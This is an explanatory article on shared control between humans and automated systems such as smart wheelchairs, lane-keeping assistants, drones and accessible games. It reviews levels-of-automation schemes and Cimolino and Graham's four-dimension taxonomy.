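# How a human and an automated agent share control: classifying supervision, influence and the merging of commands

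## What it means for two actors to control one system

In shared control, a human and an automated agent control the same system through a common interface, closely enough that each one's actions affect the other's. Engineers have built it into drones, cars that turn the steering wheel back toward the lane, surgical tools that filter out a surgeon's tremor, and video games that help a player aim. The phrase comes mostly from robotics. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, searched the library of the engineering association IEEE and found it in 348 publications from 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 from 2000 to 2016.

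### The wheelchair

A power wheelchair can be a system with two actors in control. On an ordinary one, the user drives and steers with a joystick. People with limited fine motor control can find it hard to do this accurately enough to get through a narrow doorway. A "smart" wheelchair adds sensors that detect obstacles and a program, the path planner, that works out a safe course. The program can alter the joystick command before the motors act on it, so if the user steers at a door frame, the chair goes slightly wide of it.

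Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, use a chair like this to introduce their vocabulary. The chair's interface is the set of inputs it accepts: forward, backward, rotate left and rotate right. Each actor sends a sequence of commands to the interface, and that sequence is the actor's control signal. The user's signal might be forward along a sidewalk, right at the corner, then forward again. The software produces its own signal from its sensor readings. The system constructs a third signal from these two, the shared control signal, which drives the chair. In their example, the user mistakenly commands the chair forward into traffic, and the software commands a right turn along the sidewalk instead.

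How can two signals become one? Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, tested a common recipe on a simulated wheelchair:

command = (1 − α) × user's velocity + α × planner's velocity

The weight α equals e^(−C × clearance), where clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle, scaled from 0 to 1, and C is a constant the designer tunes. At zero clearance α is 1 and the planner has full control. In open space α falls toward 0. If C were 5, the planner's command would get about 61 percent of the weight at a clearance of 0.1 and less than 1 percent at full clearance.

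Ten able-bodied people drove the simulated chair with several input devices. The average number of collisions fell from 8.55 without assistance to 1.33 with the blended signal when they used head-operated switches, and from 29 to 9.4 when they used a sip-and-puff switch, which the user works by breathing through a tube. Assistance made no significant difference with a joystick, probably because these participants could already steer well with one. The software helped most where the human's own signal was crude. This is encouraging for people who need such chairs, but none of them took part.

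A common interface can be a physical object, such as a steering wheel that a driver's hands and an electric motor can both turn. It can also be a person's own body. One system in Cimolino and Graham's survey uses electrodes on the forearm to move a novice's hand over the strings of a koto, a Japanese instrument.

### Tight coupling, and a map that never steers

The other half of the definition is that the two actors are "tightly coupled". Both act on the system directly and in real time, so whatever one does immediately changes what the other must respond to. If the wheelchair user pushes left and the chair turns less than they wanted, they push harder, and the software then has a different command to merge with its own.

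Cimolino and Graham contrast this with Apple's Maps application, which can suggest destinations based on the driver's calendar. They don't count it as shared control, for two reasons. Maps shares no interface with the driver, because it has no access to the steering, accelerator or brakes. The two also aren't tightly coupled, since the driver can leave a suggestion on the screen for ten minutes without affecting how the car drives. The suggestion may still matter a great deal, because it may determine where the car ends up.

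Abbink and colleagues define shared control more strictly but reach the same conclusion. They require the human and robot to interact throughout a cycle of perceiving and acting, on a changing task that either could do alone under ideal conditions. This definition excludes warning lights and decision-support tools because they help only with perceiving.

Cimolino and Graham give no threshold in seconds for how tight the timing must be. They think shared control can bridge a short lapse in a drone's radio link but probably cannot overcome delays as long as those in driving a robot on Mars.

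### Manual, traded, supervisory and fully automatic control

Four other arrangements are closely related to shared control. In two of them, one of the actors is missing. Manual control involves no automation, as when a cyclist steers with the handlebars. In full automation there is no human in the loop, as with the conveyor belt that carries suitcases through an airport. Abbink and colleagues think full automation works where engineers can predict the environment accurately and can accept the consequences of a failure.

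In traded control, the human and the automation take turns being in command. For example, an airline pilot flies the takeoff, hands over to the autopilot for the cruise, and takes the controls back later. In their 1978 work on undersea robots, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished trading from sharing, in which the human and the computer are active at the same time. The handover is the difficult moment in trading. Abbink and colleagues list problems that researchers identified in aviation decades ago and that persist, including fading skills, overreliance on the machine and a poor grasp of the situation when the human has to step in.

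In supervisory control, the human sets goals for an automated system, watches it work and intervenes when needed. Someone with a robotic lawnmower, for example, marks out the lawn, sets the hours, checks on the mower now and then, and stops it if it heads for the flower bed. William Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the concept in 1967, while studying control of a remote robot. Supervisory control can overlap with traded control, since a supervisor who takes over the controls is taking a turn at them. But while the automated system is in control, a supervisor is still responsible for the goal and for noticing trouble, whereas someone who has only traded control away may be doing nothing.

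These labels describe arrangements, and a single machine can switch between several of them. *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheelchair with three modes, which 21 people rode down a corridor cluttered with whiteboards and inflatable dummies, twice in each mode. In manual mode they steered with a joystick. In autonomous mode they picked a destination on a screen and the chair drove itself. In shared mode they picked a destination and could also adjust the chair's speed and direction with the joystick. The chair had 27 collisions in manual mode, 158 in autonomous mode and 18 in shared mode. Shared-mode runs took roughly 72 seconds, about 20 seconds less than manual runs, and required far less joystick use.

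Every participant did the manual runs first and the shared runs last, so practice may have improved the results in the shared mode, and the difference between 18 and 27 collisions was not statistically significant. Practice cannot explain the 158 collisions, because the riders weren't steering in those runs. The experiment supports the claim that this particular autopilot badly needed a human. It is weaker evidence that a human needs the autopilot, especially since all 21 participants were unimpaired.

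Sharing and trading control are also easier to distinguish by definition than by their effects. Robohub's *Shared control for wheelchairs* (2011) reports that the usual robotic wheelchair of its day switched control between user and robot when driving became difficult, and that some users found losing control frustrating. Continuous sharing was supposed to fix this. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on a simulated telepresence robot, a camera on wheels that a distant person drives through a headset. In the switching version, the robot followed the user's joystick commands when there were any and the automatic controller otherwise. In the shared version, the controller always drove, but the user could shift its planned path to the left or right.

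Twenty people tried both sharing and switching in a first experiment, and another twenty did so in a second while also looking out for animals. The researchers expected sharing to be less work, but scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly. Sharing scored 48.5 and switching 50.9 in the first experiment, and 50.6 and 50.3 in the second. Completion times hardly differed, and 11 of 20 people preferred switching in the first experiment and 10 of 20 in the second. For nearly every measure, there was moderate to strong evidence that the two did not differ, which is a firmer finding than failing to detect a difference. The study covers only one robot and one way of sharing, but it is a reason not to assume that the more integrated design is better.

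Researchers disagree about what counts as shared control. Abbink and colleagues exclude traded control, in which the human and the machine take turns. Cimolino and Graham treat taking turns as one way to decide whose command reaches the machine, so a system can be both shared and traded control. They include Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, in which the software drives on the highway and the driver is supposed to watch and take over in an emergency. They reserve the term for a human paired with an AI, but Ahmetovic, Manzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Control for Game Accessibility*, also apply it to two humans. They studied disabled players who hand some of a game's controls to a human copilot, using software that makes two controllers work as one.

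### Why anyone would classify these systems

Disputes of this kind are one reason to want a taxonomy. Another is that people in different fields have solved similar problems without recognizing each other's terms for them. Ahmetovic and colleagues found systems in which software contributes to control described as "partial automation", "human-AI collaboration", "human-in-the-loop" and "supervisory control". IEEE SMC's *Shared Control*, the mission statement of a technical committee that works across driving, flying, wheelchairs and remote robots, says there is little consensus on how to design such systems, and particularly on how to evaluate them.

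In *Gekku Aim*, a racing game for children with cerebral palsy, the software corrects a player's aim when they fire at a spot near an opponent. The wheelchair that steers around the door frame works in much the same way. In both cases, software monitors a person, infers what the person meant and fixes the command. Game designers call this "player balancing". For wheelchairs, Cimolino and Graham call it "AI supervisory control", a term that can mislead because the software supervises the human here, the reverse of what Sheridan meant. Because the two arrangements are so similar, wheelchair designers can borrow from games research. Cimolino and Graham note that many wheelchair evaluations have left out disabled users, so little is known about what these chairs are like to ride. Experience with games suggests that users may find the corrections both helpful and intrusive.

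An engineer can use the formula for blending two velocities to predict how the chair will move, but not whether its user will feel helped or overruled. Cimolino and Graham wanted terms that designers could use to discuss the user's experience.

A taxonomy can also reveal arrangements that nobody has tried. Cimolino and Graham classify systems by four separate questions, on the division of tasks, supervision, influence and the merging of commands. Every combination of answers describes a possible design, and some combinations will have no examples. In all nine mobility aids they surveyed, the software supervises the user. The reverse would be a chair in which the software did most of the driving and the user corrected it, and the shared mode that Xu and colleagues tested three years later comes close to that. A combination may have no examples because the design is a bad one, and Cimolino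 and Graham describe their own proposals for filling such gaps as largely speculative.

The last use of a taxonomy, making designers state who should catch whose mistakes, matters most for safety. The designers of smart wheelchairs assume that the user will err and the software will step in. The designers of Navigate on Autopilot assume that the software will err and the driver will step in. Either assumption can be reasonable, but it has to match what the person in the seat believes. If the designers expect the driver to monitor the road but the driver expects the car to do it, the road goes unmonitored.

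### A newer kind of partner

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out many steps, using software tools, to reach a goal a person has set. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the model observes its surroundings, plans, calls tools, updates its memory and checks the outcome. The term has no settled definition. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that some authors apply it to any component that answers a prompt, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of steps.

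Such a system fits awkwardly into a definition that researchers developed for joysticks and steering wheels. Suppose the wheelchair user types a request to find a workshop that can repair the chair this week and book an appointment. After that one sentence, the agent carries out a long series of searches, clicks and form entries, perhaps while the user is doing something else. It isn't obvious what their common interface is, or whether two actors who may not hear from each other for an hour are tightly coupled. The wheelchair's method of merging commands doesn't carry over either, because it isn't possible to take a weighted average of a sentence and a mouse click.

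## Earlier classifications: levels of automation, roles and layers

When Cimolino and Graham drew up their scheme in 2022, engineers had spent more than forty years classifying how people and machines divide work. The best-known earlier classification came from research on undersea robots.

### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person at the surface might operate a vehicle with mechanical arms on the seabed. Divers were reaching the depths at which they could work safely, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could handle an unfamiliar job alone. That left some mixture of human and computer control. Their list of possible mixtures has ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

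1. The human does everything up to the moment of handing the job to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the human can reject.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and announces it early enough for the human to stop it.
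7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

Suppose the vehicle's computer has selected a valve to close, and the operator is away. At level 5 the valve stays open because the computer can't act without the operator's approval. At level 6 the computer closes it unless the operator objects. From level 7 upward the operator has no say in the action, and the levels differ mostly in how much the operator finds out. The scale therefore combines at least two things in one ranking, who decides and who is informed.

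It also largely leaves out who does the physical work. At MIT, T.L. Brooks was building SUPERMAN, a system that let an operator teach a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set amount, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm repeated these steps. Once the operator had saved the routine, one button ran it. The computer moved the arm from start to finish, but the operator had worked out every step beforehand, so the system belongs at or near level 1.

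### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by giving each of four stages of a task its own level: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. On this model, SUPERMAN rates low for deciding and high for doing. A radar display that picks out the aircraft most likely to collide but leaves the controller to choose and radio the instructions rates high on the first two stages and low on the last two. A single level for the whole task might put both systems somewhere in the middle.

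The model was also meant as a procedure for designers. They choose a stage and a level, then ask how that choice would affect the person's workload, grasp of the situation, tendency to trust the machine too much, and skills over time. Then they consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. The premise is that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer can't assume that handing over a function leaves the rest of the job unchanged.

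An experiment had already given some reason to separate the stages. For *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people carry out a simulated control task while the computer took over different parts of it. People gained most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, they had more trouble recovering because they were out of the habit of acting. Performance was worse when human and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. A designer could not have predicted this last result from a single overall level of automation.

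The four-stage model still doesn't describe how commands are combined when a human and a computer act at the same moment, which is important for shared control. It can record that the action stage is partly automated, but a wheelchair that averages the user's command with the planner's and one that switches between them could both get an intermediate level for action.

### Six levels for cars

Drivers are more likely to have heard of the levels published by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes them as running from "hands-on to mind-off". Each level pairs something the car does with an assumption about the driver.

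| Level | What the car does | What the driver is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and correct the car |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the car signals |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and can bring itself to a safe stop | Nothing while those conditions last |
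| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The driver's duties change more between Levels 2 and 3 than between Levels 1 and 2. At Level 2 the car takes on one more control, but the driver must still watch the road. At Level 3 the driver largely no longer has to watch the road and must instead respond to a signal.

People find both duties hard. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 200 publications and reported that drivers who only have to supervise get bored, get distracted and trust the car too much. At Level 3, drivers who have stopped paying attention need time to work out what is happening before they can steer safely. Reaction times lengthen as the level rises. The right-hand column of the table therefore lists what designers need from drivers, which is optimistic to expect at Levels 2 and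 3.

A car's level of automation also doesn't fully describe what its driver experiences. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the level, which depends on what the car is technically capable of, from the mode it is in at a given moment. A car that can drive itself on a highway can usually also be driven by hand, with cruise control, or with steering assistance. Each higher level tends to add modes, and therefore more changes between them. Researchers have long known that pilots can lose track of which mode an aircraft is in, and they now find the same confusion in drivers. Flemisch and colleagues warn engineers against offering every mode that a car's level makes possible, because users can distinguish only a limited number.

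### Two lane-keeping assistants

Cimolino and Graham's survey includes two lane-keeping assistants that look alike on the SAE scale. Volvo's Lane Keeping Aid turns and vibrates the steering wheel when the car crosses a lane marking unexpectedly, but the driver can overpower it by turning the wheel harder. The other assistant, by Sentouh and colleagues, monitors the driver's steering and ignores steering that might take the car out of the lane or make the car unstable.

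Suppose a driver swerves left without signaling to avoid a ladder in the road. The driver turns the wheel with a torque of, say, 3 newton-meters to the left, and the assistant calls for 2 to the right. In the first car, the torques add up to 1 newton-meter to the left. The car moves left less than the driver wanted, and the driver feels the resistance and pushes harder. In the second car, if the software treats the swerve as an error, the steering follows only the assistant's command. Pushing harder makes no difference, and the car hits the ladder.

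If the driver has instead fallen asleep and one arm is dragging the wheel to the left, the weight of the arm may overpower the first assistant, while the second keeps the car in its lane. Which car is safer depends on whether the driver or the software is wrong more often, and on how bad the mistakes are.

Both assistants have the same level on SAE's scale, because the level depends on how much of the driving the car does and for how long, and the two can be identical in those respects. They are Level 1 if they steer continuously while the driver controls the speed, and Level 0 if they step in only for a moment.

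Sheridan and Verplank's older scale does slightly better here. The assistant that a driver can overpower resembles level 6, at which the computer announces an action and gives the human a chance to stop it. The assistant that ignores the driver would be at 7 or above. But the Volvo driver objects by pushing against an action that is already under way, not one that has only been announced. And a rating of 7 or more makes the second car sound highly automated, although its driver may be steering for all but a few seconds of the trip.

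Automotive engineers have terms for part of the difference. Wang and colleagues use "direct shared control" when the driver and a motor both act on the steering wheel, so the driver can feel the motor's push. In indirect shared control, software calculates a steering angle, using the driver's movement of the wheel as one input, and applies it to the front wheels. The car can then depart from the driver's command without the driver feeling it through the steering wheel.

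Cimolino and Graham's scheme puts the two assistants in the same one of its four categories because both support a driver who is mainly in control. The assistants differ in who corrects whom, how each actor responds to the other, and how the driver's and assistant's commands are merged.

### The argument over levels

Levels of automation are still in use after decades of criticism, partly because they are easy to communicate. "Level 3" fits in a headline, a contract or a statute more easily than a four-part classification does. Researchers have recently drawn up levels for AI agents too.

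Regulators can also attach duties to a level. SAE adapted its scale from one that Gasser and colleagues developed for Germany's federal highway research institute in 2012, in a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. Wang and colleagues note that the US road-safety agency later adopted SAE's levels as its template. A lawmaker deciding who is responsible for a crash first needs to know whether the driver was supposed to be watching the road, and the SAE levels specify this. How the steering motor combines torques may matter in a particular lawsuit, but it would be an unsuitable basis for a traffic code.

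Some duties, however, apply at every level. The design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that users have meaningful tasks "regardless of the level of automation". The FAA reasons that people can't stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it, and that they respond more slowly in an emergency if they have had nothing to do.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. One complaint is that designers choose a level in advance and keep it fixed. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes losses of efficiency, performance and safety to this practice, since a level that suits a quiet hour may be wrong for a busy one. The complaint is mostly about how designers use levels, since a system could change level as conditions change.

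A single scale also wrongly implies that more automation means less human control. Micron, a handheld surgical tool in Cimolino and Graham's survey, removes the fast tremor from a surgeon's hand movements and passes the slower, deliberate ones on to the tip. The software works continuously, yet the surgeon has more control over the tip than an unassisted hand would give, and may feel in complete control. The tool therefore doesn't fit well anywhere on a scale from "human" to "computer".

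The most sustained dispute is about evidence. Kaber, who helped develop levels of automation in the 1990s, later questioned the empirical basis for such models and their usefulness to designers. His article opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue addressed the concern that research methods were falling behind the cars, trucks and drones companies were already building. Kaber wanted researchers to spend less time on artificial laboratory tasks and more on the problems designers of real systems face.

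Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of this but criticized the models more bluntly. In their twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, human factors models had been of little use in predicting how well people and automation would perform. If they are right, a designer who uses a levels model to predict how operators will cope is relying on a tool that has predicted poorly in high-stakes work.

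Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach he had helped create. His model predicts that as the degree of automation rises, performance improves while the automation works but suffers more when it fails. Endsley and Kaber found this pattern when the computer carried out the actions. Wickens argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

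The two sides rely partly on different kinds of evidence. A trade-off can be real in a laboratory task and still be outweighed in a control room by training, teamwork and the quality of the displays. For control-room design, the simulator studies should count for more. This disagreement does not affect the legal use of levels, which requires only that everyone can tell which level a system is at. Flemisch and colleagues take a similar middle position, that levels are very valuable for engineering but not clear enough for users unless designers add other concepts.

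### Extend, relieve, partition

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed an unranked classification based on what the computer does for the human. When the two share control, the computer can extend the human's abilities beyond their usual limits or relieve the human by making the work easier. When they trade control, the computer can back the human up, ready to step in after a failure, or replace the human. Sheridan and Toshiyuki Inagaki later extended the list, and Cimolino and Graham discuss three of the resulting roles: extend, relieve, and partition, in which the computer takes over part of the job.

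The original roles depended on the distinction between sharing and trading control, but the two terms have proved easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues cite Sheridan and Verplank but swap the two definitions.

Cimolino and Graham object that the roles overlap. Their example is input automation, software that operates the game controls a disabled player can't use. In the racing game *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe*, one setting makes the kart accelerate constantly, as though the player were holding down the "A" button. This extends the player's abilities, because someone who can't hold the button can now race. It also relieves the player of a burden and partitions the job, since the software controls the speed while the player steers. All three labels are correct, so none of them distinguishes this game from other systems.

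The labels overlap because they describe different things. "Partition" describes how the tasks are divided, which an observer could check by looking at the software, while "extend" and "relieve" depend on who is playing. The same setting relieves a player whose thumb gets tired and extends the abilities of a player who can't press the button at all. The roles are therefore a reasonable way to explain why someone might want a system, but they are poorly suited to sorting systems into separate categories.

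Their other objection is that the roles describe the automation's purpose but not how it achieves it. Both lane-keeping assistants relieve the driver of some steering, but the driver can overrule only one of them, and the roles have no term for this difference.

### The blunt end and the sharp end

Frank Flemisch, Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine and their colleagues observe that people and machines can work together on several layers of a task at once. For driving, the layers were originally navigation, guidance and control. They describe how these became strategic, tactical and operational layers that also apply to other systems. On a highway trip, choosing the route is strategic, deciding to overtake a truck is tactical, and turning the wheel is operational. A further layer covers the cooperation itself, including any discussion of who should do what.

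Flemisch compares the arrangement between human and machine to a spear. At the blunt end, they communicate about goals and plans. Shared control is the sharp end, where they act together on the system they control. The destination suggestions from Apple's Maps, which Cimolino and Graham exclude from shared control, fit naturally at the blunt end.

Classifying each layer separately shows differences that a single overall level hides. A car may leave the route entirely to its driver, suggest when to overtake, and do nearly all of the steering. Researchers often describe a human as "in the loop" when directly controlling a system, "on the loop" when supervising it, and "out of the loop" when it runs without them. The driver of this car is in the loop for the route and closer to on the loop for the steering, so these phrases are of little use unless the layer is specified.

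Pacaux-Lemoine and Flemisch also distinguish three forms of cooperation. If human and machine have complementary abilities, they can combine them on one task. If their abilities are similar, they can split the task into parts, or each can propose a solution and they can debate which is better. The third form fits a wheelchair user and a path planner that disagree about which side of a pillar to pass, but most wheelchairs provide no way for them to debate the choice.

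Abbink and colleagues' framework, the basis of their strict definition of shared control, also arranges tasks in a hierarchy. At each level, it describes communication in terms of signals, signs and symbols, a distinction drawn by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. A steady push on the steering wheel is a signal, which the driver's hands respond to continuously. A brief vibration can be a sign, a cue for a learned response such as checking the lane. A route on a map is a symbol, which the driver must interpret and reason about.

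These frameworks can show what kinds of tasks each actor performs, on which layer the actors communicate, and whether each controls the system directly. But Cimolino and Graham point out that Pacaux-Lemoine and Flemisch's framework can't describe how the two control signals combine, and that Abbink and colleagues say little about how design choices would affect the user. Both lane-keeping assistants work on the operational layer. A designer could use the frameworks to record that the Volvo driver receives a push and a vibration, but would have to add separately that the driver can override the push.

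### Team design patterns

The last group of classifications borrows an idea from the architect Christopher Alexander, who described good buildings as combinations of reusable solutions to recurring problems, which he called patterns. Marcel Baltzer and colleagues wrote patterns for cooperation between humans and machines. Each describes a problem, a solution, its consequences and some example systems, so a designer can learn why the solution works. But Jurriaan van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson had earlier argued that patterns written in free prose are hard to compare, because no two cover quite the same points.

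Van Diggelen and Johnson built team design patterns from a fixed set of elements. Each pattern shows what type of work each member does, whether the work is physical or mental, where the members are, and how they communicate. For example, a robotic lawnmower does physical work on the lawn while its owner does the mental work of monitoring it from the house, and the two communicate through an app. This arrangement is supervisory control, and a designer can vary it one element at a time, such as by moving the owner outside or adding a second mower.

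The patterns describe a team well when its members have separate jobs, but they are less useful when two members operate the same control. In both lane-keeping cars, a driver and a machine do physical work in the same place on the same task, and they communicate, if at all, through the steering wheel. Cimolino and Graham credit van Diggelen and Johnson with showing that a classification has to cover how actors supervise each other, but conclude that the patterns can't describe how a team shares control. Cimolino and Graham's own scheme starts with what each actor does to the system and to the other actor's commands.

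## How Cimolino and Graham built their scheme, and how it divides tasks

Cimolino and Graham's scheme is a dimension space, a classification that gives each system one category on each of several dimensions. Designers already had such spaces for other purposes, including one that compares musical devices by the expertise they require and by how many things the player can vary independently. Cimolino and Graham knew of none for shared control, so they built one from existing systems.

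### Finding the systems

Because "shared control" is mostly a robotics term, searching for it alone would miss games and drawing tools that work the same way under another name. Cimolino and Graham therefore expanded their search as they went, using new terms and references from the papers they found.

Cimolino and Graham first searched Google Scholar and the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, and kept 13 of 58 candidates. They then kept 12 of 41 from two conference series on human-machine systems. In a third round, they included creative tools such as sketching assistants and kept 18 of 57 candidates. By then their search terms ranged from "player balancing" to "electrical muscle stimulation". They repeated the first search with the full list of terms, found eight more candidates and kept seven, all surgical robots. While the paper was under review, they considered four creative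 tools and added three.

That makes 168 candidates. The paper lists 55 systems, but the numbers kept add up to only 53 because the counts for the first and third rounds are each one short.

Cimolino and Graham aimed to find the boundaries of shared control and to sample the variety of designs in each field. A feature common among the 55 systems may therefore be rare among shared control systems in general.

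### From comparisons to dimensions

Cimolino and Graham compared the systems using published descriptions, diagrams, use cases and user evaluations. At the end of each round of comparison, they picked the differences that seemed most important to the user's interaction with the software, turned them into dimensions and classified every system. They split a dimension if the classification grouped two systems they thought should be apart, and merged dimensions if it separated two systems for no good reason. They repeated this until the set of dimensions stopped changing.

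Cimolino and Graham acknowledge that they made the early comparisons "informally and subjectively". This is a normal way to develop a vocabulary, but they report no test of whether other people would apply it in the same way. Engineers had published little about what some systems, such as smart wheelchairs, are like to use, so Cimolino and Graham had to infer the user's experience from the design.

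Four dimensions survived:

- **AI role:** who does which tasks, and when?
- **Supervision:** does either actor watch for the other's mistakes and act to correct them?
- **Influence:** does either actor choose its actions in response to the other's?
- **Mediation:** how do the two actors' commands become the one command the system executes?

AI role has five categories, Supervision and Influence have four each, and Mediation has two, which gives 160 possible combinations. Cimolino and Graham draw each system as a shape on a chart with one spoke per dimension. The area of the shape has no meaning, so a larger shape does not indicate a more automated system, unlike a higher position on a scale of automation levels.

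They designed the dimensions to have three properties. Totality means every system fits at least one category on every dimension. Orthogonality means a system's category on one dimension does not restrict its category on the others, so all 160 combinations should describe something a designer could build. Mutual exclusion means no system occupies two positions. The older roles of extend, relieve and partition were not mutually exclusive.

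Cimolino and Graham report that totality and mutual exclusion hold for all 55 systems. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they adjusted the dimensions until those same systems fitted. They limit the scheme to one human sharing control with one AI.

### The five AI roles

In a Supportive role, the software helps with some of the human's tasks while the human remains mainly in control. Gurnel and colleagues built a robot that helps a surgeon insert a needle into a tissue sample. The surgeon moves the needle and is involved in every part of the job, while the robot applies five forces that guide the needle toward the right position and angle.

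A Delegated role also lets the human hand tasks over to the software. With Muscle-Plotter, a person sketches a car and asks for a physical simulation of it. The software runs the simulation, then stimulates the person's muscles electrically so that their hand draws a graph of the results. Cimolino and Graham use this category for work that the human could do but would rather not, or that the software can do more precisely.

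In a Cooptable role, the software starts with the task and the human can take it over. Flemisch and colleagues modeled control of an experimental car on horse riding, where the rider tightens the reins to take more control and loosens them to leave more to the horse. The car drives itself around a racetrack, less skillfully than a person might, and the driver can "tighten the rein" to help it without taking over completely.

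A Reciprocal role combines Delegated and Cooptable. The example is the Mavic Air 2, a recreational drone whose pilot can tell it to follow and film them, then turn this off and fly by hand. If the drone loses the pilot's signal for more than three seconds, it flies back to a set location. Once the connection returns, the pilot can cancel the return flight and take over.

Cimolino and Graham class Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot as Delegated, not Reciprocal, even though a driver can hand over the highway driving and also take it back. The choice between the two categories probably depends on whose task it was at the start. Highway driving is the driver's task, so a driver who resumes it is only ending the delegation. The drone's flight home was the software's task from the start, so a pilot who interrupts it is taking over that task. Cimolino and Graham don't state this rule, but the two classifications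 are hard to reconcile without it.

In a Complementary role, the software has tasks of its own that the human never performs. Shaper's Origin, for example, is a handheld router, a power tool for cutting shapes in wood. On an ordinary router the cutter moves with the body of the tool, but on Origin the woodworker moves the frame and the software moves the cutter inside it. Rivers, Moyer and Durand describe the research behind this design in *Position-Correcting Tools for 2D Digital Fabrication*. A camera on the frame tracks its position, and the device shifts the cutter to correct the user's error, so the user can cut a complicated outline by pushing the frame roughly along it.

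Rivers and his coauthors' description also shows that the software's role depends on how one divides up the job. If the task is to cut along the line, the woodworker does it and the software corrects the result, which sounds Supportive. If positioning the frame and positioning the cutter are two tasks, the role is Complementary. Micron, the surgical tool that filters out tremor, is arranged similarly, with a person holding the body of the tool and software moving the tip. Cimolino and Graham classify Micron as Supportive and Origin as Complementary.

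Micron's tip follows the surgeon's slower movements, while Origin's cutter follows a stored path. But this is a difference in how the software responds to the human, which the Influence dimension is supposed to cover.

### One role inside another

Cimolino and Graham define four of the roles by adding something to another role. Written out, the definitions look like this:

| Role | Software helps with the human's tasks | Human can hand tasks over | Human can take over the software's tasks | Software has tasks the human never does |
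|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Yes | | | |
| Delegated | Yes | Yes | | |
| Cooptable | Yes | | Yes | |
| Reciprocal | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Complementary | Yes | | | Yes |

Every Delegated or Cooptable system is therefore also Supportive, and a Reciprocal system such as the drone meets four of the five definitions. The roles therefore can't be mutually exclusive unless each system gets only the most specific label that applies. Cimolino and Graham evidently label systems this way, since they give each one a single role.

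Even this rule can't settle every case. Suppose a later version of the router had a motor that could push the frame along a straight edge whenever the woodworker asked. The software would still have its own task, moving the cutter, and the woodworker could also hand over the task of pushing the frame. The router would be both Complementary and Delegated, and neither label is more specific than the other. A sixth category could cover this combination, but a designer using the published scheme would have to leave out one of the two labels.

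The nesting is also awkward for Cooptable. The human is primarily in control when the software has a Supportive role, but the software is primarily in control of its own tasks when it has a Cooptable role. Both can be true if the human has other tasks that the software helps with. But when the horse-like car is driving itself around the track, it is hard to say which of the driver's tasks the car is supporting.

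### When each player has separate controls

The definition of Complementary has led to a disagreement about what the scheme covers. Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments*, present GamePals, software that lets a disabled player share the controls of a commercial game with a copilot, either a person or a program. The player can keep each action, such as steering or jumping, give it to the copilot, or let both perform it. When no action is shared, the controls are completely split. Mascetti and colleagues write that this arrangement "is not considered in the taxonomy" of Cimolino and Graham.

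If they are right, the gap is serious. Ten of the 13 players in their experiment chose a complete split. The researchers also point out that when two players can perform the same action, they may not know which of them should do it.

The written definitions support Mascetti and colleagues' argument. A Complementary system must also be Supportive, which means that the software helps with the human's tasks. Cimolino and Graham add that in a Supportive role the human is engaged in all parts of the overall task. If a player steers and a program does all the jumping, the program isn't helping with the steering and the player has no part in the jumping. Read literally, the definition of Complementary excludes this game, and none of the other roles fits it better.

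Cimolino and Graham classified such games as Complementary. In *Alienated*, a one-button version of *Space Invaders*, the player presses the button to reverse the character's direction, and the software does all the shooting. Cimolino (2023), in *Improving the Accessibility of Digital Games Using Partial Automation*, describes the opposite split, in which the player shoots and the software moves the character, for someone who can press a button but can't use a joystick.

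Two exercise games in the same category also assign each action entirely to either the patient or the software, though the split differs from one patient to the next. In *Beyond Fun*, Cimolino, Askari and Graham (2021) tested the games with six people who had spinal cord injuries. In *Dino Dash*, one of the games, the player pedals to set a dinosaur's speed, steers it with a stick and presses a button to fire at rivals. If the player can't pedal, a motor turns the pedals to exercise their legs and the software sets the speed. A player who can't use a gamepad can try an arcade joystick or a switch operated by biting. If neither works, the software takes over those actions too.

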